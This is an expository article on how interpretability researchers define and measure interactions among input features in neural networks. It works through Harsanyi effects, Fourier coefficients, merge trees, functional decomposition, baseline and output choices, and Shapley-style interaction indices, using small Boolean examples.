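# Hierarchies of interactions among input features in trained neural networks

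## What it means for input features to interact

Input features interact in a trained neural network when the network's response to several of them together differs from the sum of its responses to each of them alone. For example, in a network that rates the sentiment of the phrase "not very good", "good" should push the rating up, "very" should strengthen "good", and "not" should reverse the effect of "very good". *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) uses this phrase to introduce a method that displays such groupings as a tree. "Very" and "not" carry little sentiment of their own. Their effect depends on the words beside them, and a list with one score per word cannot show that dependence.

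Interpretability is the study of what trained networks compute. Researchers in this field measure interactions among input features and often arrange them in a hierarchy, from single features through small groups to large ones. Both steps require a definition of interaction precise enough to yield a number.

A neural network is a function f with many adjustable weights. Training sets the weights so that the outputs fit a set of examples, and after that f stays fixed. In the simplest networks, each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions From Neural Network Weights*, traced interactions to the nonlinear step, since a weighted sum only adds up each input's separate contribution. For example, if x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, a unit that computes max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) outputs 1 when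 both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so neither input affects the output unless the other is 1.

A feature is one unit of the input, such as a word, an image patch or a table column, depending on how the analyst divides the input. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes a language model's rating of the review from positive to negative. Methods that assign one score per word treat "never" and "fails" as positive words, although they are positive only together, as a double negative.

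### Removing features

To find out what a feature contributes, an analyst removes it and looks at how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that most models cannot run with part of the input missing. The analyst therefore usually replaces the feature with a baseline, such as a mask token, a zero, or a value drawn from data, and this choice affects every result computed afterward.

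The value function v(S) gives the network's chosen output when only the features in the set S keep their real values and baselines replace the rest. That output is a single number, for instance the log-odds of one class. With every feature present, v equals the network's ordinary output f(x). With every feature removed, it equals v(∅), the output for an input made entirely of baselines. Features 1 and 2 interact when

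v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅) ≠ 0.

Adding feature 1 to the empty input changes the output by v({1}) − v(∅), adding feature 2 changes it by v({2}) − v(∅), and adding both changes it by v({1,2}) − v(∅). The interaction between the two features is the joint change minus the two separate changes, which equals v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅).

Suppose a network rates "good" 2, "very good" 3, "not good" −2, "not very good" −3, and every other combination of the three words 0, including none at all. The interaction between two words is the rating with both, minus the rating with each alone, plus the rating with neither. For "very" and "good" this is 3 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 1, the amount by which "very" strengthens "good". For "not" and "good" it is −2 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −4. "Not" and "very" do not interact when "good" is absent.

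Interactions can involve more than two features. The number of features in an interaction is its order, and *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) treats higher-order interactions as more complex. An input with n features has 2^n possible groups, because each feature is either in a group or out of it. Three words give 8 groups, counting the empty one, and twenty features give 1,048,576. Most groups are mid-sized. Twenty features form 190 pairs but 184,756 groups of ten. Evaluating v on every group takes one network run per group, and Kang and colleagues say that earlier interaction methods could handle up to about 20 features.

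### The Harsanyi effect

For a group of three, subtracting the effects of the single features is not enough, because the pairs inside the group may already explain part of the result. The Harsanyi effect handles groups of any size. Harsanyi (1963), in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*, used it to divide the joint earnings of a coalition of players. In the study of networks, features take the place of the players and the output takes the place of the earnings. The calculation runs from small sets to large:

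- I(∅) = v(∅)
- I({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅)
- I(S) = v(S) minus the sum of I(T) over every set T that is smaller than S and contained in it

For a pair, the last line reduces to the expression above. Expanding the repeated subtractions gives a closed form, I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, including S itself. Mathematicians call this quantity a Möbius coefficient.

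In the invented example, the smaller groups inside "not very good" have effects of 2 ("good"), 1 ("very good") and −4 ("not good"), which add up to −1. The network's rating is −3, so the interaction among all three words accounts for the remaining −2. This can be read as "not" cancelling the point that "very" added to "good" and subtracting another point.

The effects always sum to the output. More than that, for any set T, v(T) equals the sum of the effects of all groups inside T, and Harsanyi effects are the only scores with this property, as Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, note. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, therefore read each effect as a logical AND. In "sit down and take it easy", the group {take, it, easy} pushes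 the output towards the meaning "calm down" only while all three words are present. Masking any one of them removes the whole effect. (Kang and colleagues expand v in parity functions instead of ANDs, with Fourier coefficients as the weights.)

The identity holds for every function, including a network with random weights, so exact reconstruction is not evidence that a network has learned phrases. Ren and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They found that 10 to 100 effects were enough to approximate the output on masked inputs in most of the trained networks they examined, and that nearly all the other effects were close to zero.

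Single-feature scores combine these effects. The Shapley value, a widely used score of this kind, splits each Harsanyi effect equally among the features in its group. In the invented example, "not" receives −4/2 − 2/3, or about −2.67. "Good" receives 2 + 1/2 − 4/2 − 2/3 and "very" receives 1/2 − 2/3. Both equal −1/6, even though "good" carries the sentiment and "very" only modifies it. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) argues more generally that a large score alone does not show whether a feature acted by itself or by interacting with other features.

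### A function of four inputs

Let f = (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4), with all four inputs equal to 1 and all baseline values equal to 0. Then v(S) is 1 whenever S contains both 1 and 2, or both 3 and 4.

| Group S | v(S) | Sum of effects of smaller groups | Harsanyi effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 0 | none | 0 |
| Any single feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| {3,4} | 1 | 0 | +1 |
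| {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3}, {2,4} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any three features | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Every group of three contains exactly one of the two working pairs, and that pair's effect already accounts for the group's output. The full set contains both pairs, whose effects add up to 2, but its output is only 1. The four-way effect of −1 makes up the difference. These effects are the coefficients when f is written as a polynomial in 0/1 inputs: x1x2 + x3x4 − x1x2x3x4.

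The −1 reflects redundancy, since either pair would have been enough. A negative interaction can also arise because one input blocks another. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, observes that an AND with one input off, where that input blocks the one that is on, can produce the same pairwise interaction value as an OR with both inputs on, where each input substitutes for the other.

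Oh measures interaction one feature at a time, as the feature's effect in context minus its effect alone. With the all-zero baseline, feature 1 has no effect alone, and removing it from the full input also has no effect, because x3 and x4 keep the output at 1. The difference is zero because the +1 of {1,2} and the −1 of the full set cancel. Oh's procedure averages over many background rows taken from data, and if all 16 possible rows are equally likely, the result is −3/16. In both cases, one number per feature is not enough to identify the two pairs.

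### One prediction or the whole function

The table describes f at a single input. If x3 is already 0, replacing it with the baseline changes nothing, and the only effect left is the +1 of {1,2}. Such explanations are local and can differ sharply from one input to the next. In a medical-insurance model that Oh examined, for example, the interaction part of smoking's effect changes sign at a body-mass index of 30.

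A global statement concerns the function f over all its inputs. Under the definition that Tsang and colleagues use, a group of features interacts if f is not a sum of functions that each leave out at least one member of the group. For instance, {1,2} and {2,3,4} each interact in x1x2 + sin(x2 + x3 + x4). A group can therefore interact only if every smaller group of two or more features inside it also interacts.

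Harsanyi effects at one input do not obey that rule. In the four-input function, the full set has an effect of −1, but {1,2,3} has an effect of 0 because its calculation holds x4 at its baseline. With x4 set to 1, the function reduces to x1x2 + x3 − x1x2x3, and the same alternating sum gives −1. So {1,2,3} does interact in f as a whole, even though its local effect is 0. Fumagalli and colleagues use different value functions for local and global effects. The local value function is the prediction at one input, while the global ones are the variance of the predictions across inputs or the model's average loss.

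### Statistical origins

Statisticians studied interactions long before anyone trained a deep network. Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, traces the analysis of variance to Fisher and Mackenzie in 1923, who divided the variance of a measured quantity among subsets of experimental factors. Hoeffding extended the method from tables of experimental results to functions in 1948, and Sobol' derived the same decomposition in a different way in 1969. This functional analysis of variance expresses a function f as a sum of effects, one for each group of inputs. To find a group's effect, the analyst averages f over the inputs outside the group and subtracts the effects of the group's proper subsets.

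This subtraction is the same one used for the Harsanyi effect, but with averaging instead of a fixed baseline. A fixed-baseline version, the anchored decomposition, goes back at least to Sobol' in 1969, according to *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019). Fumagalli and colleagues showed that, under the same removal convention, the Harsanyi effect of a group of features in one prediction equals the group's functional ANOVA effect at that input. Averaging requires a stated distribution of inputs. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) showed that in models with separate terms for single features and for interactions, effects can move between the two kinds of term without changing any prediction.

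*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) defines two variables as interacting if the change in output from altering one depends on the value of the other. Its test for interaction works on any predictive model and uses partial dependence, the average prediction when chosen variables are held at given values and the rest vary as they do in the data. If two variables do not interact, their joint partial dependence equals the sum of their individual partial dependences, once all are centred at zero. The statistic H² is the share of the variance in the joint partial dependence that this sum does not capture.

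For the four-input function, with independent inputs that are 0 or 1 equally often, H² is 1/3 for {1,2} and 1/19 for {1,3}. The Harsanyi effect of {1,3} is zero, but its H² is not, because the average includes cases where x2 and x4 are both 1 and either of x1 and x3 makes the other redundant. Squaring discards the sign, so H² cannot show that {1,2} is a synergy and {1,3} a redundancy.

### Interaction and correlation

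Correlation is a relation between inputs in the data, while interaction concerns how the output depends on them. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2020) states that neither implies the other. For example, the pair {1,2} interacts in the four-input function even when the inputs are independent coin flips. The function x1 + x2 has no interaction, even if x1 and x2 are always equal.

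Correlation makes it harder to learn which interactions are real. Suppose that x1 and x2 are equal in every training example and that the rule that generated the data depends on x1 alone. On those examples, "x1" and "x1 AND x2" give the same output, so a network can fit the data perfectly with either. The two differ only on inputs where x1 and x2 disagree. Removing one feature creates such inputs, even though none appeared in training.

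Friedman and Popescu wanted to learn about the target, and they called an interaction spurious if it is in the model but not in the target. They warned that even a highly accurate model can contain large spurious interactions. To account for sampling noise, they generated artificial data from a model without interactions, refit the full model many times, and measured how large H² becomes by chance. Someone auditing a network is studying the network itself, so an interaction it learned from correlated inputs is a real finding even if it is misleading about the world.

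In Oh's experiments, the method recovered the interactions exactly when applied directly to known formulas. On models fitted to data from such formulas, its precision in identifying interacting pairs fell to between 0.86 and 0.91, while indices designed for the task reached 0.91 to 0.95. Some of the apparent errors may be interactions that the fitted model contains but the formula lacks.

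## What a hierarchy of interactions claims about a network

Researchers use the word "hierarchy" for several arrangements of interaction scores. Some draw a merge tree, where the leaves are single features and each inner node is a group formed by joining smaller groups. Others report nested interactions, meaning that large groups with strong interactions contain smaller groups with strong interactions. Others describe the function as a composition, which computes intermediate values from separate groups of inputs and then combines them, as in g(h1(x1,x2), h2(x3,x4)). A network can fit one description and not another, so each needs its own test.

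### Merge trees

To build a merge tree for one prediction, an analyst starts with single features and repeatedly joins groups that interact strongly until one group contains the whole input. The tree therefore ranks possible joins, and it is wrong if, at any step, another available pair of groups scored higher on the same interaction measure than the pair the analyst joined.

Singh and colleagues used such a tree to trace a recurrent network's error on a single sentence, a film review that it had wrongly rated as positive. In the tree for that sentence, "a great ensemble cast" was positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" was negative, and the rating turned positive only where the two phrases joined.

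Clustering always returns a tree, so the existence of a tree is not evidence of hierarchy. On text, the procedure of Singh and colleagues stops only when it has selected every word. It would build a complete tree even for the function 4x1 + 3x2 + 2x3 + x4, in which no features interact. Its joining score is the score of the enlarged group minus the score of the group before it grew, and in an additive function this difference is just the added feature's own contribution.

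The scores at the nodes of a hierarchy are more informative than its shape. In *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) label each join in a sentence with an interaction benefit. For "green hand" in "he is a green hand", they calculate the Shapley value of the two words as one unit, then subtract the Shapley value that each word has when the other is absent. In an additive function, every such benefit is zero.

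The benefits at all the joins add up to the sentence's total interaction benefit. This total is the same for every binary tree over the same words, so it can't be used to show that one tree is better than another. Zhang and colleagues therefore also estimate how much interaction with neighbouring groups each join leaves out. They count only adjacent groups, reasoning that distant words usually interact weakly. This measure would miss a strong link between the first and last words of a sentence.

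A tree can also show an order where the function has none. The four-way AND, x1 AND x2 AND x3 AND x4, is symmetric in its inputs, so any pairwise score that preserves this symmetry gives all six pairs the same value. *A cost function for similarity-based hierarchical clustering* (Dasgupta, 2015) assigns each tree a cost by multiplying each pair's similarity by the number of leaves in the smallest subtree that contains both items, then adding up the results. A low cost means that similar items join early. Dasgupta proved that if every similarity equals 1, every binary tree over n items has a cost of exactly (n³ − n)/3, so all 15 possible binary trees over four items have a cost of 20.

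The result is different for (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4). When the similarities are the pairs' Harsanyi effects, the tree that joins 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 has a cost of 4, while the other 14 trees have costs between 6 and 8. Comparing a tree's cost with those of the alternatives tests whether the order of the joins means anything.

### Nested interactions

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that when many features interact strongly in a large language model, subsets of those features usually do too. A strong interaction whose subsets interact only weakly is evidence against a hierarchy. Testing for a hierarchy requires a rule for which interactions count as strong and which subsets to check. *ProxySPEX* counts the k interactions with the largest scores as strong and checks the subsets that leave out exactly one feature.

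Their scores are Fourier coefficients, which describe the value function v with parity functions instead of the ANDs behind Harsanyi effects. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) defines the parity function of a group T as 1 if an even number of the group's features are present and −1 if an odd number are. The Fourier coefficient of T is the average of v(S) times this parity over all 2^n sets S:

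F(T) = (1/2^n) Σ (−1)^(|S∩T|) v(S)

Here |S∩T| is the number of features that S and T share. F(∅) is the plain average of v, and the magnitude of F(T) measures the strength of the group.

The four-input function outputs 1 for 7 of the 16 sets, so F(∅) = 7/16. Feature 1 is absent from two of those seven sets and present in five, so F({1}) = (2 − 5)/16 = −3/16. Five of the seven sets contain both features 1 and 2 or neither, and two contain only one of them, so F({1,2}) = (5 − 2)/16 = 3/16.

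| Group | Fourier coefficient | Harsanyi effect |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 7/16 | 0 |
| Any single feature | −3/16 | 0 |
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 3/16 | +1 |
| {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3}, {2,4} | −1/16 | 0 |
| Any three features | 1/16 | 0 |
| {1,2,3,4} | −1/16 | −1 |

The seven largest Fourier coefficients are perfectly nested. Leaving one feature out of {1,2} gives {1} or {2}, and leaving out the remaining feature gives the empty set. All of these sets are among the seven. By the same rule, the three non-zero Harsanyi effects are not nested at all. Leaving one feature out of {1,2} gives a single feature, which has no effect. The full set contains {1,2} and {3,4}, but leaving one feature out of it gives a group of three, which also has no effect.

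The two scores differ because a Harsanyi effect holds all other features at their baselines, while a Fourier coefficient averages over every combination of them. Kang and colleagues list conversions between such scores. The Harsanyi effect of S is (−2)^|S| times the sum of F(T) over every group T that contains S. For feature 1, the eight coefficients in that sum add up to zero.

Three-way parity shows the reverse pattern. It outputs 1 when an odd number of x1, x2 and x3 are 1. Its Fourier coefficients are 1/2 for the empty set, −1/2 for {1,2,3}, and 0 for every single feature and pair. Its Harsanyi effects are 1 for each single feature, −2 for each pair and 4 for all three, so every non-empty subset of a strong group is also strong. The interaction between x1 and x2 is −2 when x3 is 0 and +2 when x3 is 1. The pair's Harsanyi effect is the value at x3 = 0, while its Fourier coefficient reflects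 the average over the two values of x3, which is 0.

Geneticists face the same choice when they measure how mutations modify each other's effects. *The context-dependence of mutations* (2015) describes two mutations, one in a protein and one in the molecule it binds, whose interaction nearly disappears when the protein carries another mutation. Averaging over backgrounds therefore gives a weaker interaction than measuring against the reference protein. *Walsh coefficients and circuits for several alleles* (2024) gives an extreme case, where an interaction between two genes averages to zero and appears instead as a three-way effect.

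Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* that an AND of d features has 2^d non-zero Fourier coefficients. These all have the same magnitude. Suppose a language model responds to a five-word phrase only when all five words are present. Its 32 coefficients are perfectly nested, although no shorter part of the phrase has any effect. Nested Fourier coefficients can therefore come from a single AND, and Butler and colleagues' finding does not by itself show that language models build long phrases from meaningful short ones. Measured by Harsanyi effects, the same phrase is one isolated interaction, so calling a network's interactions "hierarchical" is ambiguous unless the author names the score.

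### Composition

Composition is a property of the function itself, whatever score an analyst uses. *KAN 2.0* (2024) explains it as a kind of symmetry: if f depends on x1 and x2 only through h(x1,x2), then changing x1 and x2 without changing h leaves f unchanged. In the four-input function, a change to one input has to pass through both stages to affect the output. Switching x1 changes the output only if x2 is 1, so that x1 AND x2 changes, and x3 AND x4 is 0, so that the result of the OR changes too.

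The claim rules out some functions only if h discards some information. If h could encode both of its inputs in full, every function would qualify. Engineers who divide logic circuits into blocks use a version called Ashenhurst–Curtis decomposition. *Practical Boolean Decomposition for Delay-driven LUT Mapping* (2024) states that h must have fewer outputs in this decomposition than the group it summarises has inputs, so h can output only one bit for a group of two binary inputs.

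*A Relational Approach to Functional Decomposition of Logic Circuits* describes a test that can refute a proposed grouping. The analyst draws a chart with a column for each setting of the proposed group and a row for each setting of the other inputs, then merges identical columns. If more than two distinct columns remain, one bit is not enough. The chart for x1 and x2 in the four-input function is:

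| (x3,x4) | (x1,x2) = 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first three columns are identical, so the chart has only two distinct columns, distinguished by the value of x1 AND x2. The chart for x3 and x4 works the same way. The chart for x1 and x3 has four distinct columns, which rules out that grouping. The function is thus a clean composition of {1,2} and {3,4}, even though its Harsanyi effects are not nested.

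Interactions can also be nested in a function that does not compose. The function that outputs 1 when exactly one of x1, x2 and x3 is 1 has Harsanyi effects of 1, −2 and 3 for groups of one, two and three features. These are almost the same as the effects for three-way parity, which are 1, −2 and 4, and they are just as nested. Parity composes because it depends only on whether x1 and x2 differ, together with x3, but the exactly-one function needs more than one bit about x1 and x2 because it must distinguish whether neither, one or both are 1.

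Aaronson, in *Algorithms for Boolean Function Query Properties*, proved that every function with binary inputs and a binary output has a unique tree decomposition, apart from trivial double negations. The decomposition is unique only if large AND, OR and XOR gates are kept whole, because their inputs can be bracketed in any order. For example, a four-way AND can be written as (x1 AND x2) AND (x3 AND x4) or as x1 AND (x2 AND (x3 AND x4)), and all 15 binary trees over its inputs fit it equally well. Aaronson represents it as one node with four branches, whereas a binary tree imposes an arbitrary grouping. The number of valid groups grows quickly with the number of variables, since every subset of the variables in a plain OR is a valid module (*A Polynomial Time Delta-Decomposition Algorithm for Positive DNFs*, 2018).

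### Overlapping groups and shared sub-functions

Any two groups in a tree are either nested or disjoint, but interactions can overlap without being nested. Consider a selector that outputs x1 when x2 is 1 and x3 when x2 is 0. Its non-zero Harsanyi effects are +1 for {3}, +1 for {1,2} and −1 for {2,3}. A tree that contains {1,2} must omit {2,3}, although the two interactions are equally strong. *Practical Boolean Decomposition* allows for such cases with the form g(h(bound, shared), shared, free), in which the shared inputs (x2 in the selector) feed both h and g.

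A directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links without loops, can represent this overlap because one node may feed several others. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) use such graphs in *Neural Sculpting* to describe the sub-functions of a task. They call two sub-functions input-separable if their inputs do not overlap, and call a sub-function reused if it has two or more outgoing links.

Ren and colleagues build an And-Or graph from the interactions themselves. When several strong groups share a subset of features, the graph gives that subset its own node and links it to each group. The extra node shortens the description, but it is not evidence that the network computes the subset separately.

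*Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) calls a function compositionally sparse if a graph of reasonable size can compute it from parts that each take only a few inputs. The paper proves that every efficiently computable function has this property. Calling a network "compositional" in this sense therefore rules out almost nothing, and a testable claim has to specify the graph.

Even then, several graphs can fit the same function. The four-input function can also be written as (h OR x3) AND (h OR x4), where h is x1 AND x2. This graph reuses h and never computes x3 AND x4. Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026) note in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* that inputs and outputs may therefore not be enough to identify the graph, even in a benchmark whose designers know which graph generated the data.

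### Internal values, human concepts and other inputs

A network can compute the four-input function without representing x3 AND x4 anywhere. *KAN 2.0* reports a similar case in a real network trained to multiply x by y. The network's nodes can only add, and its connections apply learned one-variable functions. It learned the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, so its intermediate values were built from x + y and x − y.

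*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs two noisy systems, one with feedback loops and one without, that have identical input-output behaviour at a chosen delay. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can't distinguish the systems, however many are run. Recording from a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

Ordinary training does not reliably produce an internal structure that matches the task. Patil and colleagues trained networks on a task in which two outputs depend only on x1 and x2, and two others depend only on x3 and x4. All the networks learned the task perfectly. In those with one hidden layer, the connection weights reflected the separation. In those with two or three hidden layers, statistical tests did not detect it, although pruning made it detectable.

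Finding an intermediate value inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Zhou and colleagues trained ordinary dense networks on functions with known intermediate values and tested them with probes, which are simple models that predict a value from a layer's activations. On a four-level tree, probes predicted the lowest-level values from the first hidden layer with an R² of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect. They then altered the part of the activations that matched those values and compared the network's output with what the true function would give. The R² for this comparison was only between 0.33 and 0.41, so the network's output followed changes to those values much less accurately than the probes predicted them.

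Evidence from inside a network may also support more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerated the candidate explanations for small networks trained on binary functions. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms passed causal tests on the same network.

A strong interaction does not have to match a human concept either. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* calls groups with Harsanyi effects "interactive concepts", but describes them as not exactly fitting human cognition. Its example is a small ball and a large ball in an image. People recognise both equally easily, but the large ball is a higher-order interaction because it covers more pixels and a network has to check all of them.

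Merge trees and the nested interactions that Butler and colleagues report are local to a single input. Ren and colleagues point out that a group of pixels covering a cat's head may have a strong effect, while the same pixels in a picture of a bus have almost none. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) cites evidence that strong interactions overlap considerably among inputs of the same category, but this is an empirical regularity that an analyst has to check for each network.

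A composition found by masking has the same limitation. In the four-input function, the 16 masked versions of the all-ones input are all of the possible inputs, so a result about v is also a result about f. But the masked versions of a sentence are a tiny fraction of the sentences a language model can receive, so a composition that holds for all of them may fail on a different sentence.

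## Choosing a baseline, an output and an interaction score

Before computing an interaction, an analyst has to decide what counts as one feature, what replaces a missing feature, which output to explain and which formula to use. Each decision can reverse the sign of an interaction even though the network stays the same. An analyst who tries many combinations and keeps the neatest result may be describing those choices more than the network.

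### Dividing the input into features

In text, a feature may be a token (a word or piece of a word) or a whole sentence. In an image, it is usually a patch. Larger units take less computation because they form fewer groups. A review of five sentences has 32 possible groups of sentences, but about 10^30 groups of tokens if it contains 100 tokens. However, if each sentence is one feature, an interaction within it, such as between "not" and "good", becomes part of the sentence's own score and cannot be measured separately. If the units are very small, two halves of a rare word may interact strongly just because neither half means anything alone.

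The division can even change the kind of interaction that appears. An example is f = (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4), with all inputs 1 and all baselines 0. If the analyst merges x1 with x2 and x3 with x4, either unit is enough to turn the output on, as in an OR, so the Harsanyi effect between the units is −1. If the analyst instead merges x1 with x3 and x2 with x4, the output turns on only when both units are present, as in an AND, and the effect is +1.

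Inputs that combine images and text can use both image patches and text tokens as features. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) explained the outputs of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. They treated the image patches and caption tokens as features of the same input, about 60 to 72 in total, so that they could measure interactions between a word and a part of the picture.

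### Choosing a baseline

Jumelet and Zuidema describe three main ways to fill in missing features. A static baseline uses a fixed value, such as zero or a padding token. An independent baseline draws replacements from data regardless of the remaining features and averages the outputs. A conditional baseline also averages the outputs, but draws only replacements that are plausible given the remaining features.

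The difference matters when features are correlated. Suppose that in the data x1 always equals x2 and x3 always equals x4, and that each pair is 1 half of the time, independently of the other pair. For the all-ones input, the interaction between features 1 and 2 in f is:

| Baseline | v(∅) | v({1}) and v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, all zeros | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Independent draws | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | +1/4 |
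| Conditional draws | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | −1/4 |

With conditional draws, keeping x1 = 1 guarantees that x2 is also 1, so either feature alone determines the output. The negative score reflects the redundancy of x1 and x2 in the data, even though the network combines them with an AND. Conditional draws can also assign an effect to a feature the network ignores, if that feature predicts one the network uses.

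For this reason, a static or independent baseline is better suited to studying what a network computes. In favor of independent draws, Jumelet and Zuidema cite the causal argument that removing a feature is an intervention and should therefore break its link to the other features. A conditional baseline instead shows what one can infer about the output from the remaining features in realistic data.

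Conditional draws avoid unnatural inputs. The other two baselines create cases such as x1 = 1 with x2 = 0, which never occurs in the data above. Training does not directly constrain the output there, so the network may behave erratically, and the interaction score will include that behaviour. But conditional draws require a second model to propose replacements, and its errors affect the scores too. A language model that fills the gap in "not very ___" may also write "good" again, so the word has not really been removed.

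Static baselines can also fail to remove a feature. For example, replacing a black pixel with zero leaves it unchanged. In f, if the baseline for x3 is 1 instead of 0, feature 3 has no effect in any group. The +1 that belonged to {3,4} then moves to feature 4 alone, and the pair disappears from the results.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, showed that a wrong baseline can also create interactions. Their example is the function w(x − 2)(y − 3) at x = 3 and y = 4. With baselines of 2 for x and 3 for y, replacing either input with its baseline makes the function zero, so the only nonzero Harsanyi effect is w, for the pair. With baselines of 1 and 1, the empty set has an effect of 2w, x has −4w, y has −3w and the pair has 6w. In a single product of this kind, m wrong baselines can produce up to 2^m effects instead of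 one.

They then computed a ratio that reflects how much of the original effects remained after masking and how much new effect the masking introduced. Lower is better. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, zeros scored 1.17 and average pixel values 0.30. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, zeros did better than averages, at 0.66 against 0.80. Conditional draws scored 0.38 and 0.40 on the two datasets, respectively. The lowest ratios, 0.22 and 0.12, came from baselines that Ren, Zhou and colleagues learned by looking for the simplest set of effects. That goal is close to what the ratio measures, so the result is weaker evidence that the learned baselines represent absence correctly. The change in ranking between zeros and averages is more useful in practice, because it suggests that no fixed value is best for all images.

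Some researchers delete words from text instead of replacing them, as Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) did with film reviews in *Faith-Shap*. Deletion avoids an artificial mask token, but it moves later words to earlier positions and can leave an ungrammatical sentence. Since every option has drawbacks, it is sensible to repeat the analysis with a second type of baseline and check which interactions keep their sign and approximate rank.

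### Choosing the output

A classifier usually computes a logit and then converts it to a probability. For two classes, the logit is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Because the conversion follows a curve that flattens near 0 and 1, it can create interactions.

Suppose a network's logit is 0 with no clues, and each of two clues adds 2. With both clues the logit is 4, so their interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.500 with no clue, 0.881 with one and 0.982 with both. The clues' interaction measured in probability is therefore 0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.500, or about −0.28. The second clue raises the probability less than the first because the probability is already close to 1.

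The interaction measured in probability depends on the starting logit. The same clues interact by about +0.28 from a logit of −4 and not at all from −2. Other features in the input set the starting logit, so two clues can look cooperative in one sentence and redundant in another, even if the network only adds their logits in both.

The choice between probabilities and logits may affect published interaction scores. Tsai and colleagues explained the probability that a review was positive, as computed by the language model BERT. In one negative review, "appalling" and "waste" had an interaction of +0.357. Two negative words that each subtract 2 from a logit of 0 would have an interaction of +0.28 solely because the conversion from logits to probabilities is nonlinear. Part of the reported score could therefore come from using probabilities, and repeating the calculation in logits would show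 how much.

Logits are usually the better choice for studying how a network combines evidence. Probabilities suit questions about the reported risk or a decision threshold. With more than two classes, a single raw logit can mislead, because adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If that shared amount depends on two features together, it creates an interaction in the raw logit that has no effect on any prediction. Taking the difference between two classes' logits cancels the shared amount.

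### Scores that average over contexts

The interaction between two features can depend on which other features are present. If T is a set of other features, the joint effect of i and j in context T is

Δ(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

For a larger group S, Δ_S(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(T ∪ L), where the sum runs over all subsets L of S. A positive value means the group's members reinforce each other in context T beyond the effects of its smaller subgroups. A negative value for a pair can mean redundancy or blocking. The Harsanyi effect uses only the empty context, while the scores below also use other contexts, with different weights.

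**The Shapley interaction index** of a group of s features, in an input with n features, is

Σ [t! (n − t − s)! / (n − s + 1)!] Δ_S(T),

where t is the size of T and the sum runs over every set T outside the group. These weights give each context size the same total influence. For a pair among four features, contexts with zero, one and two other features each count for a third.

The index works for groups of any size, but the scores do not add up to the output. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, illustrate this with the function x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1x2x3. Each pair scores c/2, so the three pairs' scores add up to 1.5 times the actual interaction c.

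**The Shapley-Taylor index**, which they proposed instead, requires the analyst to choose a maximum order k. Groups smaller than k receive their Harsanyi effects. A group of exactly k features receives

(k/n) Σ Δ_S(T) / C(n − 1, t),

where C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1. All the scores up to order k add up to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the full set of features. In the example above, each pair receives c/3. The index achieves this by moving every interaction larger than k down to the groups of size k, so a pair's score may partly reflect a three-way or ten-way interaction.

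**Faith-Shap** treats the problem as regression. It looks for scores E(T), for groups of up to k features, whose sums come as close as possible to the network's outputs on masked inputs. It minimises

Σ μ(S) [v(S) − Σ E(T)]²,

where the inner sum covers the groups T inside S with at most k features. The weight μ(S) is proportional to (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]. The empty and full inputs have infinite weight, so the scores must reproduce those two outputs exactly.

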